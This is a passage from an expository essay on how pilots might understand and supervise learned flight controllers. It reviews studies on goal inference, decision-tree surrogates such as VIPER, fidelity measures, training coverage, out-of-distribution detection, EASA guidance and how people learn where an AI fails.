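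Baker and colleagues tested their account with animations of agents moving through simple mazes. Each agent could stay put or step in any of eight directions, and each step carried a small penalty, so a rational agent would take the shortest route. In three experiments, people inferred an agent's goal while it moved, inferred it in retrospect, or predicted what the agent would do next. The researchers concluded that people's inferences about goals were approximately rational in this simple setting. They also cite evidence that infants between six and twelve months old expect even a moving shape on a screen to take an efficient route to its goal, including after the obstacles have changed.

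If the habit is this natural, pilots may not need much training to use it. But the maze experiments left out one of the difficulties that Dennett raised. The model assumed that the agent could see the whole maze, so observers never had to work out what the agent knew. When a controller has limited sensors, a pilot would often have to work out what information it has.

The same mathematics can help researchers estimate a person's mental model without asking about it. In *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction*, Brooks and Szafir (2019) had 102 people steer a character past a virtual robot on a grid, after telling them whether the robot would stand still, move at random, head for a fixed spot or chase them. The participants' moves gave some indication of which behavior they expected, although inferences from the moves could be noisy. Similarly, a pilot who reaches for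 the controls just before a learned controller turns may be revealing what they expect it to do.

### Do people look for goals unprompted?

People may infer goals when a figure in a maze is plainly heading somewhere, but may not do so for trained policies in general. In *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019) compared two tasks. They recruited 147 people online, showed them a summary of an agent's behavior, asked them to predict nine further actions, and then asked how they had made their predictions.

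One task used a grid of colored tiles, where the agent gained or lost points according to the color it stood on. The other simulated HIV treatment, and the agent chose one of four combinations of two drugs based on six blood measurements. The researchers disguised the disease, drug and measurement names, so participants had only bar charts and the treatments paired with them. In the HIV task, 78% of participants described matching patterns, for instance by looking for the example whose chart was most like the new one. Only one participant described inferring a goal. In the grid task, 27% described inferring a goal, such as reaching a blue square, and 15% described matching patterns. The rest gave descriptions too vague to classify.

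People who looked for goals in the grid task predicted 66% of the agent's actions correctly, compared with 27% for those who matched patterns and 20% for random guessing. This is the best evidence here that thinking about goals helps people predict a policy. However, it comes from 31 people who described their own methods afterwards, and those who spotted the goal may also have been paying closer attention. The task also suited looking for goals, since a computer program that inferred the objective from a summary chosen for that purpose got all nine questions right. Some participants inferred the wrong goal, thinking the agent was heading for the center of the screen, although they had been told that its behavior depended only on color.

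The difference between the tasks probably comes from what people knew about the actions. A step to the left plainly leads to the tile on the left, but planning a treatment requires knowing what the drugs do. Lage and colleagues had expected this to make goals harder to use in the HIV task, and they suggested afterwards that familiarity might be one reason people choose one method over the other. Pilots know what a turn or a reduction in power does to an airplane, so in this respect they are closer to the participants in the grid task. They would lose some of that advantage in a damaged aircraft because they would no longer know how it responds to the controls.

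Summaries also worked better in the HIV task when they suited the way people thought. Participants who saw examples chosen for pattern matching averaged 45% correct, compared with 33% for those who saw examples chosen for inferring goals. The choice made no significant difference in the grid task. An instructor who picks demonstrations to reveal an objective could therefore do worse than one who shows typical cases, if the pilots aren't looking for an objective.

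In the second task of *Can you see how I learn?*, 34 observers watched videos of a simulated robot arm with continuous actions learning to push a box of medicine across a table. They readily described its behavior in terms of goals. Some goals were outcomes, such as getting the box to the target, and others were about how the arm did the job, such as working accurately or safely. In the early videos, observers also thought the robot was trying to learn about its surroundings, but such answers had almost disappeared by the last videos.

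However, the researchers had already described the robot's objective and reward to these observers, and asked them outright in the questionnaire what goals the robot had. An earlier round of interviews was less leading about goals, since nine people were asked what was going on in the agent's "brain" and why it behaved as it did. They made 23 inferences about goals and 50 about how the agent made decisions. One inferred goal was to reach the exit "as safely as possible", even though the reward did not include safety, so people can attribute goals that a controller doesn't have. Neither study tested whether thinking about goals helped anyone predict an action.

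Research on robots in general has a similar gap. Thellman and de Graaf's overview of how people perceive robot minds starts from the finding that people explain behavior by ascribing intentional states. Thellman and Ziemke, quoted by Datteri, hold that people tend to do this with robots "without reflecting on the reality of those states". When experimenters showed people photographs of a humanoid robot and offered them a mental and a mechanical explanation of its behavior, the answers leaned toward the mechanical explanation, but a substantial number favored the mental one. Ascribing mental states to an automated vehicle also affects how willing people are to trust it. Researchers have paid much less attention to whether these ascriptions produce correct predictions, which is what a pilot would need.

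### Choosing behavior that reveals the objective

The engineers know the objective, so the simplest course is to tell the pilots what it is. Designers can also have the machine announce its plans. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) describes an experiment in which people read a robot's plan one action at a time and tried to identify which of three goals it was pursuing. Other designers have built displays that break the expected reward into its parts. But a pilot who is told that a controller weighs comfort against punctuality still doesn't know how much turbulence it will accept to save five minutes. Well-chosen examples can show this.

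Huang and colleagues developed a way to choose which situations to show people who are learning how a simulated self-driving car behaves. The car had continuous steering and acceleration, and its reward was a weighted sum of five quantities, including its closeness to another car, its acceleration and its distance from its goal. Viewers had to get a sense of the weights. They can learn almost nothing about the weights from many situations, because a cautious car and an aggressive one drive alike on an empty road. They can learn much more from a busy merge, where the car has to either speed up and cut in or slow down and go behind.

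Their algorithm simulates a viewer who starts by considering many possible sets of weights. After each clip, the viewer rules out every set that would have produced a clearly different path. The algorithm picks the clip that would leave the viewer most confident in the true weights. For a viewer with perfect eyesight and judgment, a single clip was enough, because every other set of weights would have produced at least a slightly different path. Real people can't see such small differences, so the researchers also tried several versions in which the simulated viewer confuses similar paths.

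People recruited online watched the clips, then picked the car's path from four options in each of six new traffic situations. Their scores also took their confidence into account. People scored significantly higher with clips chosen for the best of the imperfect simulated viewers than with the single clip chosen for the perfect one. They did not score significantly higher than people shown eight clips from randomly chosen situations (p = 0.23), which is roughly what a passenger would see without any teaching. The number of clips made almost no difference to scores.

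The researchers then noticed that people who had seen the car merge behind another car, but never cut in front, tended to think that it always merged behind. These people did worse on questions about cutting in than people who had seen neither maneuver. When the clips covered both options in every type of situation, the carefully chosen clips finally beat the random ones, though only just (p = 0.049, without correction for the number of comparisons). Covering both options with randomly chosen clips was not enough.

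These mistakes are a problem for the view that operators understand a controller through its goals. Someone who understood the trade-off would realize that a car which drops back when the gap is small might cut in when the gap is large. The participants seem to have learned "this car merges behind", which is closer to a rule for a mode than to an objective. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may first decide which strategy the car will use and only then picture the exact path. The participants were lay people choosing among four drawn paths, and pilots who know the objective beforehand might generalize better. Even so, an instructor who shows pilots a learned controller slowing down for turbulence should also show them a case in which it keeps its speed.

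## The case for simplified rules and decision trees

The people who concluded that the self-driving car always merges behind had inferred a rule from a handful of clips. The case for simplified rules is that if people are going to reduce a controller to rules anyway, engineers should extract good rules from the network and teach those. Pilots already learn conventional automation one mode and one rule at a time, so this training would be familiar to them.

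An airline can print written rules in a manual, an examiner can test pilots on them, and one pilot can brief another on them, which is impossible with knowledge that nobody can put into words. A rule can also cover a situation the pilot has never met, and it gives a definite answer. A pilot who knows only that a controller gives comfort more weight than punctuality still has to guess how much more.

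Simplified rules usually take the form of a decision tree, a set of yes-or-no questions in which each answer leads either to another question or to a command, called a leaf. A tree that approximates a learned policy is a surrogate for it, and its fidelity is how often, or how closely, its output matches the policy's. A good extraction method should also group situations better than pilots would on their own. The imaginary pilot who thought a controller was gentle at night had picked the wrong variable, but an algorithm that compares thousands of varied simulated flights could find that weight, rather than the time of day, makes the difference.

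### A three-leaf tree for the climb

In the invented climb, the learned controller commands 1500·tanh(e/800) feet per minute when the aircraft is e feet below the target altitude. A tree with three leaves might describe this as 1,500 feet per minute when e is more than 600, 750 when e is between 200 and 600, and 0 otherwise.

| Feet below target (e) | Learned controller (ft/min) | Tree (ft/min) | Tree's error (ft/min) |
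|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 1,480 | 1,500 | +20 |
| 1,000 | 1,272 | 1,500 | +228 |
| 601 | 954 | 1,500 | +546 |
| 599 | 952 | 750 | −202 |
| 400 | 693 | 750 | +57 |
| 201 | 369 | 750 | +381 |
| 199 | 366 | 0 | −366 |

The largest errors fall beside the thresholds. Between 601 and 599 feet, the controller's command changes by about 2 feet per minute, while the tree's drops by 750. Adding leaves would reduce the errors but give the pilot more to learn. The tree would need eight leaves to keep every error within 100 feet per minute, even though this controller responds to only one quantity.

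### VIPER: extracting a tree from a network

The obvious way to get a tree is to fit one to recordings of the network, but a tree made this way can fail when it has to act on its own. If the three-leaf tree flew the aircraft, it would level off 200 feet below the target and stay there. The recordings would contain few examples of that situation, because the learned controller never levels off there.

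Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, introduced a method called VIPER that deals with this problem. It starts from a trained network and its Q values, and then repeats four steps:

1. Run the current tree in simulation and record the situations it gets into. In the first round there is no tree yet, so the network runs instead.
2. Label each situation with the action the network would take there, and add it to the examples from earlier rounds.
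3. Give each situation s the weight V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). V(s) is the total reward to expect if the network stays in charge, and the second term is the total to expect after the worst available action.
4. Draw a new sample in which situations with more weight turn up more often, and fit a fresh tree to it with a standard algorithm.

After a set number of rounds (80 for the video game Pong), VIPER keeps whichever tree did best in testing.

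If the network always takes the best action, this weight equals the score HIGHLIGHTS uses to choose clips. In the earlier example, when VIPER fits the tree, the situation with another aircraft just overhead would count 440 times as much as the one in clear air. A small tree has room for only a few questions, and the weights make VIPER use them where a wrong action would do a lot of harm.

Collecting training examples from the tree's own runs can make a large difference to its performance. *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (Paleja, Niu and colleagues, 2022) reports results for a simulated moon landing in which the teacher network scored 299. A 256-leaf tree fitted only to the network's own behavior scored −286. A 32-leaf tree scored 185 when trained with DAgger, the older method on which VIPER builds, which also collects situations from the tree's own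 runs but does not weight them. VIPER's weights allow a smaller tree. For a perfect score at Pong, Bastani and colleagues needed a tree of 7,967 nodes with DAgger but only 769 with VIPER, counting each question and each leaf as a node.

A tree of 769 nodes still contains 384 questions. One question was enough to keep a pole balanced on a moving cart, and 15 were enough for a simplified version of Pong. But for a simulated running robot with continuous commands, the tree had 9,757 nodes, or nearly 5,000 questions, which is more than any pilot could learn. It scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Smaller trees score lower. At Pong, a tree of 127 nodes won by 20 points instead of 21, and one of 31 nodes only drew level with the opponent. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees are larger than their performance requires. But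 a good small tree may not exist, and *Iterative Bounding MDPs* (2021) points out that an extracted tree performs poorly when trees approximate the original policy badly.

Bastani and his co-authors wanted decision trees so that a computer could prove properties of a controller, such as that it never loses the game. The size of a tree therefore mattered less to them than it would to a pilot, and they did not test whether people could learn from the trees.

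### What a fidelity figure means

A tree can score about as well as the network and still be a poor guide to what the network does. Bastani and colleagues give an example equivalent to the following corridor, with numbers added here. An agent starts in the middle. A side door near the left end is worth 30 points, the right end is worth 29.5, and the left end is worth nothing. The network walks left and takes the door. A policy that always walks left agrees with the network at every step except the one at the door, and earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees at almost every step but earns 29.5. The researchers therefore judge a tree by how much reward it loses, which is sensible if the tree will be in control. But someone who used the second policy to predict the network would expect it to walk right when it walks left.

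Fidelity is the better measure for prediction, but a percentage can be hard to interpret. Suppose a tree agrees with a controller in 95% of seconds. If the errors were independent, the chance of agreement throughout 30 seconds would be 0.95³⁰, or about 21%. To raise that chance to 50%, the tree would need to agree in 97.7% of seconds.

In practice, a tree's errors are not independent, because they occur in particular regions, usually near its thresholds, and an aircraft that enters such a region takes a while to leave it. If we count the three-leaf tree as agreeing with the controller whenever their outputs are within 250 feet per minute of each other, it agrees 95% of the time over a 19,000-foot climb lasting about 14 minutes. They disagree only in the last thousand feet, in two continuous periods of about 19 and 24 seconds.

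As a result, nearly 90% of 30-second stretches contain no disagreement, far more than the 21% that independent errors would give. But during most of those stretches the aircraft is just climbing at its full rate, which the pilot can predict without the tree. The tree does worst during the level-off, the phase it was needed for. A fidelity figure for each phase of flight would be much more useful to the pilot than one figure for the whole climb.

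### Trees that replace the network

The fidelity problem disappears if the decision tree is itself the controller. A pilot who follows the right branch and does the arithmetic correctly then knows the exact command.

Such trees are hard to train. Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small adjustments, but slightly changing the threshold of a yes-or-no question usually changes none of the answers, so the training algorithm gets no signal about whether the change helped. Earlier researchers avoided this problem by training a "soft" tree, in which each question combines all the measurements and gives a probability of going left or right. After training, they hardened the tree by keeping only the most important measurement in each question and turning the probabilities into yes or no. The hardened tree can behave very differently from the soft one. When Paleja, Niu and colleagues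 tried this, the score fell from 1,000 to 5 on pole balancing and from 465 to about −43,500 on a lane-keeping task.

Their own method, interpretable continuous control trees, makes each question a strict yes-or-no test at every step of training and uses the soft version only to calculate the next adjustment, so the final tree is the one that was tested throughout. Each leaf contains a short linear formula instead of a fixed command. In the altitude example, a middle leaf that gave 1.46e + 75 would stay within 35 feet per minute of the learned controller, whereas the fixed value of 750 is off by up to 383.

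In the lane-keeping task, a tree with 125 adjustable numbers and 16 leaves, each using two measurements, scored 459, while a neural network with about 69,000 adjustable numbers scored 478. In the moon-landing task, an eight-leaf tree of the same kind scored 258 and the network scored 299. The tree caught up when each leaf's formula could use all eight measurements, but it was then harder to read. On a simulated multi-lane road, the tree scored 1,280 and the large network scored 1,012. A smaller network scored 1,239, so part of that gap probably reflects a poor choice of network. Extracting a tree sometimes worked as well as training one directly. On a figure-eight track, a 16-leaf tree extracted with DAgger scored 1,114, slightly more than any of the directly trained trees.

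These were all simulations, apart from a demonstration with 14 small robot cars. Even a readable tree can be hard to use. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (2023), a longer account of the method, gives one branch of a moon-landing tree. If the left leg is off the ground, the horizontal velocity is above −0.07 meters per second and the angular velocity is above zero, then the main engine is set to 2.1 times the tilt plus 0.2, and the side engines to 9.8 times the tilt minus 0.5. The paper recommends such trees to engineers, who can check the lander's behavior in awkward cases or edit a threshold. An engineer at a desk could do that easily, but a pilot would have to remember 16 formulas, two for each of the eight leaves, and pick the right pair while landing.

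Because the tree is the controller, editing the tree changes the controller's behavior. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a 50-person study of what happens when users can modify an AI teammate's tree between rounds of a task. Regulators would be very unlikely to let pilots edit a certified flight controller, but engineers could move a threshold that kept surprising pilots.

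### How well people use trees

Small decision trees can help people predict a machine's behavior, at least when they have time to read them. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments in the building game Minecraft, in which a person and a computer-controlled teammate gather materials for a house. In the first, 48 people watched three games of about ten minutes each and answered multiple-choice questions every two minutes. They had no explanation of the teammate's behavior in one game, saw a short phrase such as "Craft Axe" in another, and saw the teammate's decision trees with the active branch highlighted in the third.

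People predicted the teammate's behavior significantly better with the trees than with no explanation (p < 0.05). The paper reports no such gain for the phrases, although they did help people understand what the teammate was currently doing. This is roughly what one would expect, because a phrase, like a mode label, names only the current activity, while a tree also gives the conditions under which it will change. But each tree had only four leaves, and the researchers had written them by hand as the teammate's actual policy, so they had perfect fidelity. Anyone who extracts a tree from a large network will probably have to give up some fidelity or accept a much bigger tree.

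In the second experiment, the researchers timed 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience as they built the house with the teammate. They classed 17 participants as experts and 13 as novices, based on how fast each had built the house alone. The novices finished significantly sooner with the phrases than with no explanation, but the trees gave them no such benefit. The experts took longer when they had an explanation. They were also slower with a second tree, which showed how the teammate guessed what the person was doing, than without it. The researchers suspect that the experts already had a fair idea of what the teammate would do, so reading about it distracted them.

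The groups were small, and the researchers formed them after seeing the results. Still, both experiments are consistent with the idea that studying a tree helps people, but consulting it while they work burdens them. Pilots could learn a tree in a classroom and fly with only a short label on the display, much as they do with conventional modes.

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2023), in *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies*, tested several ways of presenting the same rules. They recruited 231 people online to watch four eight-second clips of a simulated self-driving car on a three-lane highway. After each clip, participants chose the car's next actions from five options. They then repeated the task with an explanation of the car's policy, presented as a decision tree, a computer program or one of two versions of a text. The survey took 18 minutes on average.

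With the explanation in front of them, participants who had the tree correctly answered 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions than those who had either text, according to the researchers' regression. Yet participants rated the more readable text as more useful than the tree, so an airline that asked its pilots which format they preferred might choose the less effective one.

The tree's advantage also depended on readers' experience of computer science. Among those with little experience, scores that took confidence into account improved more with the readable text than with the tree. This is hard to reconcile with the overall result, because only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience. Pilots are used to branching checklists, which may help them with trees even if they have never programmed, but the study can't establish this.

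Trees are also quick to work through by hand. In a user study reported in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), people got through a set of five prompts significantly faster with a tree or a list of rules than with a small neural network, and found them easier to use. This is a weak comparison, however, because neural networks are hard to work through by hand. People also may not read the whole tree. In *EUCA* (2021), many lay people who were shown explanations of predictions such as house prices looked only at the branch that applied to their own case. A pilot who did this would learn the branches for ordinary flights and miss the ones for rare situations, even though covering rare situations was one reason to use rules.

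### Sorting simulated near-collisions

Engineers have used a more expressive kind of tree to understand failures of ACAS X. The failures came from a method that uses reinforcement learning to steer a simulator toward the most likely ways for two aircraft to nearly collide (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018, *Adaptive Stress Testing*). This method can produce far more failures than anyone wants to read one by one. *Interpretable Categorization of Heterogeneous Time Series Data* (Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2017) sorts them into groups and gives each group a readable description.

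Their data covered 10,000 simulated encounters with a prototype of ACAS X. In 863 of them, the aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. Each encounter lasted 50 seconds, with 77 measurements per second. An ordinary decision tree handles such data badly because each split tests only one measurement at one moment, such as the climb rate at second 31. If the same maneuver happens three seconds later in another encounter, the tree classifies that encounter differently.

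Lee and his co-authors allowed each question to be a logical statement about the whole encounter. A grammar sets out which pieces the statement can contain, such as "at some point", "for all time", "and" and "less than", and how they fit together. A search algorithm then looks for the statement e with the lowest value of

f(e) = w₁I + w₂N

where I measures how mixed the two resulting groups are, N is the length of the statement, and the weights w₁ and w₂ set how much each matters. The search therefore favors statements that separate near-collisions cleanly and are also short. A simple substitution turns the result into English, for example "at some point, advisory is active and pilot is responding".

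The best version classified 95.9% of encounters correctly, compared with 93.8% for an ordinary tree. Both figures make the trees look better than they are, because always answering "no near-collision" would have been correct in 91.4% of cases. The F1 score, which accounts for both missed near-collisions and false alarms, was 0.88 for the new trees and 0.80 for the ordinary ones.

One of the trees, four questions deep, sorted the near-collisions into six groups. In one group, an aircraft suddenly climbed or descended toward the other in the last few seconds, too late for any reasonable system to help. In another, two aircraft at nearly the same height crossed in altitude after one pilot received an advisory but before that pilot began to respond. When the pilots followed their advisories, the aircraft moved closer together, and the corrected advisory came too late.

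The ACAS X developers used the results, but the researchers did not test how well anyone understood the descriptions. The tree predicts whether an encounter will end in a near-collision, not which advisory ACAS X will give next, so it is not a surrogate for the policy. But its descriptions are closer to how pilots talk than a list of thresholds is. A pilot could remember that an advisory may change late if the aircraft cross before anyone responds. An extraction method that used the same grammar might produce similar rules for a controller's commands.

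### False modes and stated errors

Paleja, Niu and colleagues prefer trees that replace the network because an explanation fitted afterwards may be wrong and mislead people. The three-leaf tree shows how this could happen to a pilot. It appears to show a capture mode starting at 600 feet, but the controller has no such mode. At 800 feet the command has already fallen to 1,142 feet per minute, so a pilot who trusts the tree may suspect a fault. At 600 feet the pilot expects a sudden drop that never comes. In ordinary mode confusion, the pilot can notice the mistake by checking the display, but a display that showed the tree's active branch would reinforce it.

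A tree can match a network's test results and still behave differently. Bastani and colleagues extracted a tree for their simplified version of Pong that played perfectly, as the network did. Using verification software, they then found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle could swing back and forth and miss. The original network did not have this fault, so someone who had learned its behavior from the tree would have wrongly expected it to miss. It would be more dangerous if the network had a fault that the tree lacked, because the operator would expect the network to cope and would not be ready to step in.

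A tree may also make people think better of a machine than they should. In the second Minecraft experiment, all three versions of the teammate ran the same program, but participants rated the one that came with trees as more intelligent than the one with no explanation. Those trees were accurate, so the experiment doesn't show that people put too much faith in inaccurate ones.

Defenders of surrogates can reply that pilots routinely use approximations. A common rule for planning a descent allows three nautical miles for every thousand feet, which is about 5% steeper than the standard three-degree path. The rule does little harm because pilots know it is rough and keep checking their height. A surrogate could be just as safe if pilots knew where it might be wrong and by how much.

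One way to tell them is to put a range in each leaf instead of a single number. For the invented climb, the tree would then give 950 to 1,500 feet per minute above 600 feet, 370 to 950 between 200 and 600, and less than 370 below that. These ranges are correct everywhere, to within rounding, and they meet at the thresholds, so the pilot has no reason to expect a jump. They are less precise than single numbers, since the pilot knows the command only to within 550 feet per minute for most of the climb, but they are still precise enough to prevent a false alarm at 800 feet.

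Ranges are easy to find for a controller whose command varies smoothly with a single input. With a dozen inputs, engineers would have to search each leaf for the policy's most extreme commands, and unless they could prove that they had found them all, the ranges would be estimates. Any stated error also holds only for the conditions in which someone measured it. VIPER collects its examples in simulation, so if the simulator never produces a violent gust, the pilot can't use a 95% fidelity score to judge how the controller will respond to one.

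## The case for teaching where the controller can be relied on

The reliability view holds that operators don't have to predict what a learned controller will do next, as long as they know in which conditions it is dependable and when to take over from it. For example, a pilot who knows that a surrogate's fidelity score doesn't apply in violent gusts can take over before flying into one, even if nobody has a better surrogate for gusts.

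Pilots already treat some conventional systems this way. An automatic landing system has published wind limits. A pilot using it in fog checks that the wind is within those limits, watches that the aircraft stays close to the runway centerline and the glide path, and abandons the landing if it doesn't. The pilot doesn't try to predict each movement of the rudder. This approach could suit a trained policy well, because a list of the conditions in which the policy works may be far shorter than any description of what it does. It could also help pilots decide whether to intervene when a command looks odd. In the invented climb, the learned controller starts easing off more than a thousand feet below its target. A pilot who knew that engineers had tested it thoroughly in ordinary climbs would have a good reason not to intervene.

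Pilots are unlikely to work out where a learned controller can be relied on by watching it. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's ability to judge each other's competence doesn't carry over to autonomous systems, which often succeed and fail in ways no human would. A captain who sees a copilot land smoothly in a strong, gusty crosswind can safely assume that the copilot will manage a light, steady one. A learned controller might handle the strong crosswind but mishandle the light one if its training included few light winds.

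### The stated domain and the training data

A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which its designers intend it to work. For a learned landing controller, it might include runways up to 8,000 feet above sea level and crosswinds up to 30 knots. Engineers choose the domain and write it down, often before they have trained anything. Training coverage is the set of situations that the training data or simulation sampled, and a pilot can't find it by reading the limits in a manual.

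The stated domain can be wider or narrower than the range of conditions covered in training. Engineers might train the controller in crosswinds up to 40 knots and state a limit of 30, to leave a margin. They might also state 30 knots because the aircraft can withstand that much, even though the simulator rarely combined a heavy aircraft with crosswinds above 20 knots. A pilot who landed a heavy aircraft in a 28-knot crosswind would then be inside the stated domain but relying on the network to extrapolate. A policy can also be trained on a situation thousands of times and still handle it badly.

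### An invented example: 20,000 landings in 100,000 cells

Suppose the landing controller responds to five variables: runway elevation, temperature, aircraft weight, crosswind and approach speed. The engineers divide each into ten bands. Every combination of bands is a cell, so there are 10⁵ = 100,000 cells. They train the controller on 20,000 simulated landings, each of which counts as one sample. Even if no two landings share a cell, training can touch at most 20% of them. If the simulator draws each variable evenly and independently, some landings will share a cell, and the expected proportion is slightly lower:

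1 − (1 − 1/100,000)²⁰·⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 18%

An engineer who checks one variable at a time would see no sign of this. Each band of each variable contains about 2,000 landings.

| Variables checked together | Number of cells | Average landings per cell | Expected share of empty cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 100 | 200 | 0% |
| 3 | 1,000 | 20 | 0% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 2 | 14% |
| 5 | 100,000 | 0.2 | 82% |

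A list of ranges in a manual corresponds to the first row. Recorded flights would probably cover even less, because their variables tend to move together. High airfields are usually cool, for instance, and the hottest days come mostly at low ones. In the extreme case, each one-band rise in elevation would come with a one-band drop in temperature and a one-band change in each of the other three variables. Training would then cover every band of every variable but only ten of the 100,000 cells. A pilot landing at a high airfield on a very hot day would find both numbers within the printed limits, even though the controller's training had never included the two together.

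An empty cell isn't necessarily dangerous. A network that has learned to land in the neighboring cells will often interpolate correctly, and some cells describe landings that no aircraft would make. The percentage also depends on how finely the engineers divide the variables. With five bands each, there would be only 3,125 cells, and the same 20,000 landings would cover about 99.8% of them. A coverage figure therefore means little without the width of the bands and a reason for choosing it, ideally that the right command varies little within a cell.

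### Detecting unfamiliar situations

Software can check the whole combination of values, which a list of ranges can't. A density estimate measures how common situations like the present one were in the training data. An out-of-distribution detector computes a score, which may be a density estimate or come from the network's own output, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. The hot day at the high airfield should get a low density, because no landing in the training data resembles it.

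These methods make errors in both directions. Liang, Li and Srikant reported in 2018 on detectors for networks that classify photographs, with the threshold set so that the detector wrongly flagged 5% of familiar images. In one of their tests, the usual method at the time let through 34.7% of the unfamiliar images, and their own method let through 4.3%. Density estimates can also fail completely. Nalisnick and colleagues found that models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers than to the kind of picture they were trained on.

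Even the better detector of Liang and his co-authors would be hard to use in a cockpit because most of its alarms would be false. Suppose that one landing in a thousand takes the controller outside its training data and that the detector performs as well as theirs did. Over 1,000 landings, it would raise about 50 false alarms and would probably catch the one real case, so only about one alarm in 53 would be genuine. Pilots would soon learn to ignore it. Engineers could adjust the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more real cases. Flight data are simpler than photographs, which may make detection easier, but a hot day at a high airfield may be harder to detect because it differs much less from the training data than a photograph of a house number differs from one of a horse.

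### What EASA asks developers to define, monitor and tell the crew

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, set out detailed guidance for machine learning in the second issue of its concept paper, published in March 2024. The guidance sorts systems by how much authority they have. At Level 1, the system assists and the person acts. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions automatically, but the person oversees it and can override it at any time. A learned controller supervised by a pilot would normally be at Level 2, and the pilot would need to know when to override it.

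Under the 2024 guidance, developers should provide evidence that their data are complete and representative and that the trained model also works on data it hasn't seen. They should specify an operational design domain for the learned component and design the system to monitor whether inputs stay within that domain's ranges and distribution. Crew training should cover what to do when the monitor reports a problem. If developers met these objectives fully, a pilot would have some protection against the empty cells in the landing example. But *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) finds that EASA gives only limited guidance on how to use assumptions about a system's operation to define a domain for the learned component and then for each neural network in it.

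EASA (2026) sets out broader expectations in a paper for a conference of civil aviation directors in September 2026. Developers should show that a system works safely within its "declared operational domain", and users need to know its limitations and assumptions. EASA says that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough" and that the human role has to include training, alerting, override and recovery. It suggests that authorities ask developers what the system should not be used for, whether their tests cover abnormal conditions and edge cases, and how operators will detect drifting data and unexpected behavior once the system is in service.

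Little of this is binding yet. In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the EU's AI Act. Bailey (2025) reports in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* that the agency planned a second proposal for 2026 to bring this general framework into the rules for particular areas of aviation. The 2024 guidance mainly covers supervised learning, in which a network learns from labeled examples, and adds some first objectives for unsupervised learning, in which the examples have no labels. It postponed reinforcement learning to a later update. A proposed third issue of the concept paper, released in June 2026, covers reinforcement learning and automation that runs without a person present. EASA (2026) invited comments on it until 12 August.

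EASA's 2024 guidance also limits supervised learning, at first, to components below the two most demanding assurance levels for aircraft software and hardware. Those levels normally apply where a failure could destroy the aircraft or seriously endanger the people on board. Airline pilots in Europe are therefore unlikely to supervise a learned controller with full authority over the flight path any time soon.

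Industry is writing a separate standard for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE, a European standards body for aviation electronics, calls it ED-324, and its American partner SAE International calls it ARP6983. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft between 1 August and mid-September 2025. Slides that SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented that month gave a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists a target of 30 June 2027 for both the standard's supporting information, which is still a draft, and a report on gaps in the standard's coverage of reinforcement learning. Developers of controllers trained that way will therefore wait longest for agreed methods.

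Some pilots want more than a list of limits. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, the European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, considers "black box" systems unsuitable if nobody can understand or trace how they reach their decisions. A supporter of the reliability view could answer that pilots can safely use a system without understanding its decisions, as long as someone has tested it well enough to know where it fails. The landing example shows how much testing that could take.

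### How people learn where a machine fails

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied how well people can learn an AI's error boundary, the line between the cases it gets right and those it gets wrong. Online workers played a game in which an AI called Marvin judged whether objects on an assembly line were defective. For each object, a worker either accepted Marvin's verdict or pressed a "compute" button that supplied the right answer. Accepting a correct verdict earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing. The researchers generated the rule for defects at random, so workers could score well only by learning when to trust Marvin.

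Workers got better with practice. One of them played a version in which Marvin failed on every small circle. After an expensive mistake, she learned to override Marvin on small red circles, and later on small blue ones. She realized that color was irrelevant only after another mistake. Most of her errors came before round 45. It would be too dangerous for a pilot to learn a landing controller's limits by making mistakes, which is a good argument for teaching those limits beforehand.

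Simple boundaries were easier to learn. Workers scored higher when a single condition described all of Marvin's failures, such as "red and square", than when it took two, such as "red and square, or small and circle". Scores generally fell as the objects gained more visible features. When the number of features stayed the same, scores rose as the condition became more specific. If Marvin fails only on small red circles, workers can trust it on more objects than if it fails on all circles.

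Less consistent failures also made it harder for workers to learn when to trust Marvin. In some versions, Marvin failed on only 85% or 70% of the objects that met the condition, but never on any others, and the share of workers who chose correctly still rose as the game went on. When Marvin failed on 85% of the objects that met the condition and 15% of those that didn't, that share rose very little and stayed close to 50%.

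This last result may understate how well people learn. In that version, accepting a verdict on an object that didn't meet the condition earned an average of 0.85 × 4 − 0.15 × 16 = 1 cent, compared with 4 cents in the other versions. A worker who understood the boundary perfectly might still have pressed "compute" to avoid the occasional loss of 16 cents. But Bansal and colleagues hired only 25 workers for each version and excluded those who scored in the bottom quarter, so the remaining workers probably learned better than a typical group would. *Navigating AI Errors*, a July 2026 abstract, notes that little prior research has compared different patterns of AI error.

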